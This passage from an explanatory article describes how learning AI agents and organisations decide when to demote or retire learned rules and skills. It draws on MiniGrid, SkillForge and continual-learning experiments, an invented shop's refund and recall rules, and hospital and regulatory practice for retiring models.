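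The rule can keep making mistakes while the shop looks for the faulty part. Having staff handle all 20 requests costs $20 a day, while one wrong refund costs $30, so the shop should suspend the rule before investigating. A game-playing agent has less reason to suspend a rule first, since a wasted move does little harm.

Counterexamples can also be mistaken. Wang and colleagues describe an early version of their system that had to learn which soil nutrients make a plant grow. It found the right rule but later retired it because nothing grew on a tile with the right nutrients. Growth also needs a seed, and the game doesn't show whether a tile contains one. The researchers blamed this and two other faults when that version failed all six of its test tasks. In the shop, somebody should therefore read the contradictions before retiring a rule for good.

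### An unannounced change in MiniGrid

Wang and colleagues tested whether EvoBelief could recover from an unannounced change. In MiniGrid, a simple grid game, the agent had 24 steps to open a locked door and pick up a box in the next room. It could choose from three keys. The red one matched the door but never worked. The blue one worked for the first 20 episodes, and the green one for the next 20. Two harder versions added an unusual requirement. In one, the agent had to drop the key and close the door again before it could lift the box. In the other, it had to unlock the door and then operate it a second time with empty hands.

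The researchers compared EvoBelief with the same agent without learned rules and with WorldEvolver, an existing method that learns from past transitions. Each figure is the success rate over 60 episodes before or after the switch:

| Version of the game | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key switch only | 48% before, 50% after | 20% before, 27% after | 83% before, 78% after |
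| Door must be closed again | 0% before, 0% after | 0% before, 0% after | 62% before, 95% after |
| Door needs a second action | 2% before, 0% after | 7% before, 17% after | 78% before, 82% after |

The simplest version shows the effect of the key switch most clearly, because most of the gap in the other two comes from the unusual requirement. In the simplest version, EvoBelief's success rate fell by five percentage points. In the second version, it rose from 62% to 95%, but the first 20 episodes include the time EvoBelief needed to learn the game, and everything except the key stayed the same afterwards, so the increase doesn't mean that the switch was harmless.

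One published run shows the delay. A rule about the blue key guided the agent's plans until episode 20, then failed in episodes 21 and 22. The system then stopped counting evidence from before the switch. The agent used experiments and its ordinary guesses to succeed again in episode 24, and it validated a rule about the green key in episode 26.

On the two harder versions, the full system succeeded in 79% of episodes, but in only 0.4% without experiments. A shop that demotes a rule similarly needs a way to collect new evidence, or the rule can never return. The published comparisons don't include a version that learns rules but can't retire them, so we can't tell from them how much of the recovery came from retirement.

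In another set of runs, Wang and colleagues let rules act after a single supporting case, without independent confirmation. The success rate was 68%, compared with 70% for the full system, which they report as a null result. The game involves no chance, so two failures are strong evidence that a rule is outdated. A refund rule with a constant 2% error rate will also fail twice eventually, so the shop needs a drift test that accounts for the normal error rate.

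MiniGrid contains a change, but VEPA's shuffled test events did not change over time. We therefore can't tell from Nguyen and colleagues' results whether the guardrail would withdraw an outdated rule in time.

### Retiring skills that fail

SkillForge uses success rates to decide which skills to keep. A skill's score is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded when it had that skill. Every ten training steps, the system applies these criteria:

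| Change of status | Success rate | Minimum number of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Trial to active | any | 10 |
| Active to stable | at least 0.7 | 30 |
| Stable to active | below 0.5 | none |
| Active to retired | below 0.4 | 20, or 50 for the original skills |

The gap between 0.7 and 0.5 keeps a few results from switching a skill back and forth. The minimum of 20 uses protects new skills from early bad luck. Demotion is weaker here than in EvoBelief, because the agent keeps using a demoted skill. The skill only loses its protection from retirement, and the system can demote and retire it in the same round.

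The score is a lifetime average, so it changes slowly. Suppose a skill has succeeded in 80 of 100 uses and then starts failing 80% of the time. The average would take another 200 uses, including 160 failures, to fall to 0.4. If the system always multiplied the old counts by 0.95 at each new use, 22 uses would be enough.

A success rate also doesn't measure how much a skill helps. A skill that raises success on very hard tasks from 10% to 35% would score below 0.4 and could lose its place, while a useless skill for easy tasks would become stable. Each task's result also counts toward the score of every skill the agent retrieved for it, usually six. Ge and colleagues report that 93% of the retirement decisions matched an analysis that left out one skill at a time, which suggests that sharing credit among skills rarely changed these decisions in their benchmarks.

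Retirement helped modestly. When the researchers turned off both retirement and the limit on library size, success fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on household tasks, from 78.4% to 75.9% on shopping tasks and from 48.7% to 47.9% on questions that required searching. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Retiring skills that nobody uses

A simpler approach is to delete lessons that the agent has stopped choosing. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that repeatedly try to improve a machine-learning program. After each attempt, the agent can write down lessons for later attempts. The system deletes any lesson that the agent hasn't chosen for five attempts in a row. Averaged over three models and two benchmarks, this improved scores by 4.1% relative to keeping every lesson. Merging similar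 lessons improved scores by 2.2%, and turning proven lessons into permanent instructions improved them by 3.0%.

The agent started each task with an empty library and made 50 or 100 attempts at that task, so a lesson it had ignored five times was probably irrelevant to the task. The experiment can't show whether the same lesson would have helped on another task a month later.

A limit of five attempts is also stricter for some models than for others. One model in the study chose between 6.4 and 7.1 lessons per attempt, while another chose only 0.5 to 0.6. Suppose each had ten equally useful lessons and chose among them at random. The chance of a given lesson going unused for five attempts would be less than 1% for the first model and about 75% for the second. Before copying the limit of five, a developer should check how often the agent uses its skills.

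Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, tested what happens when the tasks change. Their agent learned skills for algebra, then geometry, then number theory. The library had a fixed size, and when it was full, the basic version deleted the least-used skills. Another version merged related skills and protected those that had been useful in the past. After the last stage, the researchers tested both versions on all three subjects:

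| Subject | GPT-5 nano, basic | GPT-5 nano, protected | GPT-4o mini, basic | GPT-4o mini, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (first) | 84.3% | 85.9% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Geometry (second) | 58.9% | 59.3% | 50.8% | 51.1% |
| Number theory (last) | 85.4% | 87.8% | 73.5% | 76.1% |

The protected version did better in every comparison, by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to the basic version's loss of older skills, and report that its algebra results got worse as it moved on to other subjects. But the largest gains were in number theory, the subject the agent had just studied. Forgetting old subjects can't easily explain those gains, so merging may have helped by improving the library overall.

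These results are compatible with those of Tam and colleagues. Deleting unused skills helped when the agent stayed on one task, but seems to have done some harm when earlier kinds of task came back. A shop's work is closer to the second case, because Christmas, sales and product recalls recur.

### Rules for emergencies

Suppose the invented shop has a learned rule to stop selling a product and alert the manager if the supplier reports a safety defect. The rule might fire once in two years. Any limit based on recent use would delete it, and it would never collect 58 supports. But if it saves $5,000 each time, it is worth almost $7 a day on average. The refund rule fires thousands of times as often but saves $20 a day in staff reading time.

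The shop should therefore retire a rule for lack of use only if the situation it covers can no longer arise, for example because the shop has stopped selling the product. A rule stored as text takes almost no space. If a long list of rules confuses the agent, the shop can move rare ones to an archive and have a program search the archive for each new case.

A rule may also go unused because its condition is broken. A count of zero, like that of the phone rules that never fired in Wan and colleagues' test, doesn't show whether a rule is useless, faulty or waiting for a rare situation. To check that the rule still works technically, the shop could send the assistant an invented recall notice in a test system twice a year and see whether the right product goes off sale and the alert reaches the current manager. This drill doesn't test whether stopping sales is the right response to every real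 recall, so the rule shouldn't have much authority. It could pause sales for an hour, which is easy to undo, and leave the rest to the manager.

### What hospitals and regulators do

Medicine has more experience with old models than agent research has, but El Arab and colleagues found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change and retire them. They screened 628 records and included 18 studies, only a few of which followed AI systems in live or nearly live use. Most of the 18 studies came from high-income countries, and a large share were in radiology. The review excluded internal hospital reports and regulatory databases, so hospitals may have withdrawn models that the review missed.

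The studies describe several responses short of withdrawal. One team changed the rules for sending images to the AI system, fixed technical faults and replaced a model. In another study, consultants reviewed cases a second time, tracked patients who came back, and compared results between software versions. A third team kept monitoring a model while hiding its output from clinicians, and found that its performance stayed stable even though conditions had changed. El Arab and colleagues conclude that monitoring was more useful when the hospital had already decided who would respond to a warning and how. They caution that this pattern comes from very different studies and has not been tested as a standard.

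US regulators have used two of the triggers. Since the end of 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will test them and assess the risks. Banks have relied more on scheduled reviews. In guidance from 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, advised banks to review each model at least once a year, and more often if necessary. Regulators revise such guidance, so a bank or manufacturer has to check which version is in force.

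A yearly review would be too slow for the refund rule, which could make almost 1,500 wrong decisions in a year at an error rate of 20%. A plan for future changes is easier to borrow. Before the rule becomes active, the shop could write down which changes will send it back to shadow mode, how many new cases it will then need, and which manager may restore it. That manager wouldn't have to invent a standard on the day the rule fails, when staff may be busy and keen to have it back.
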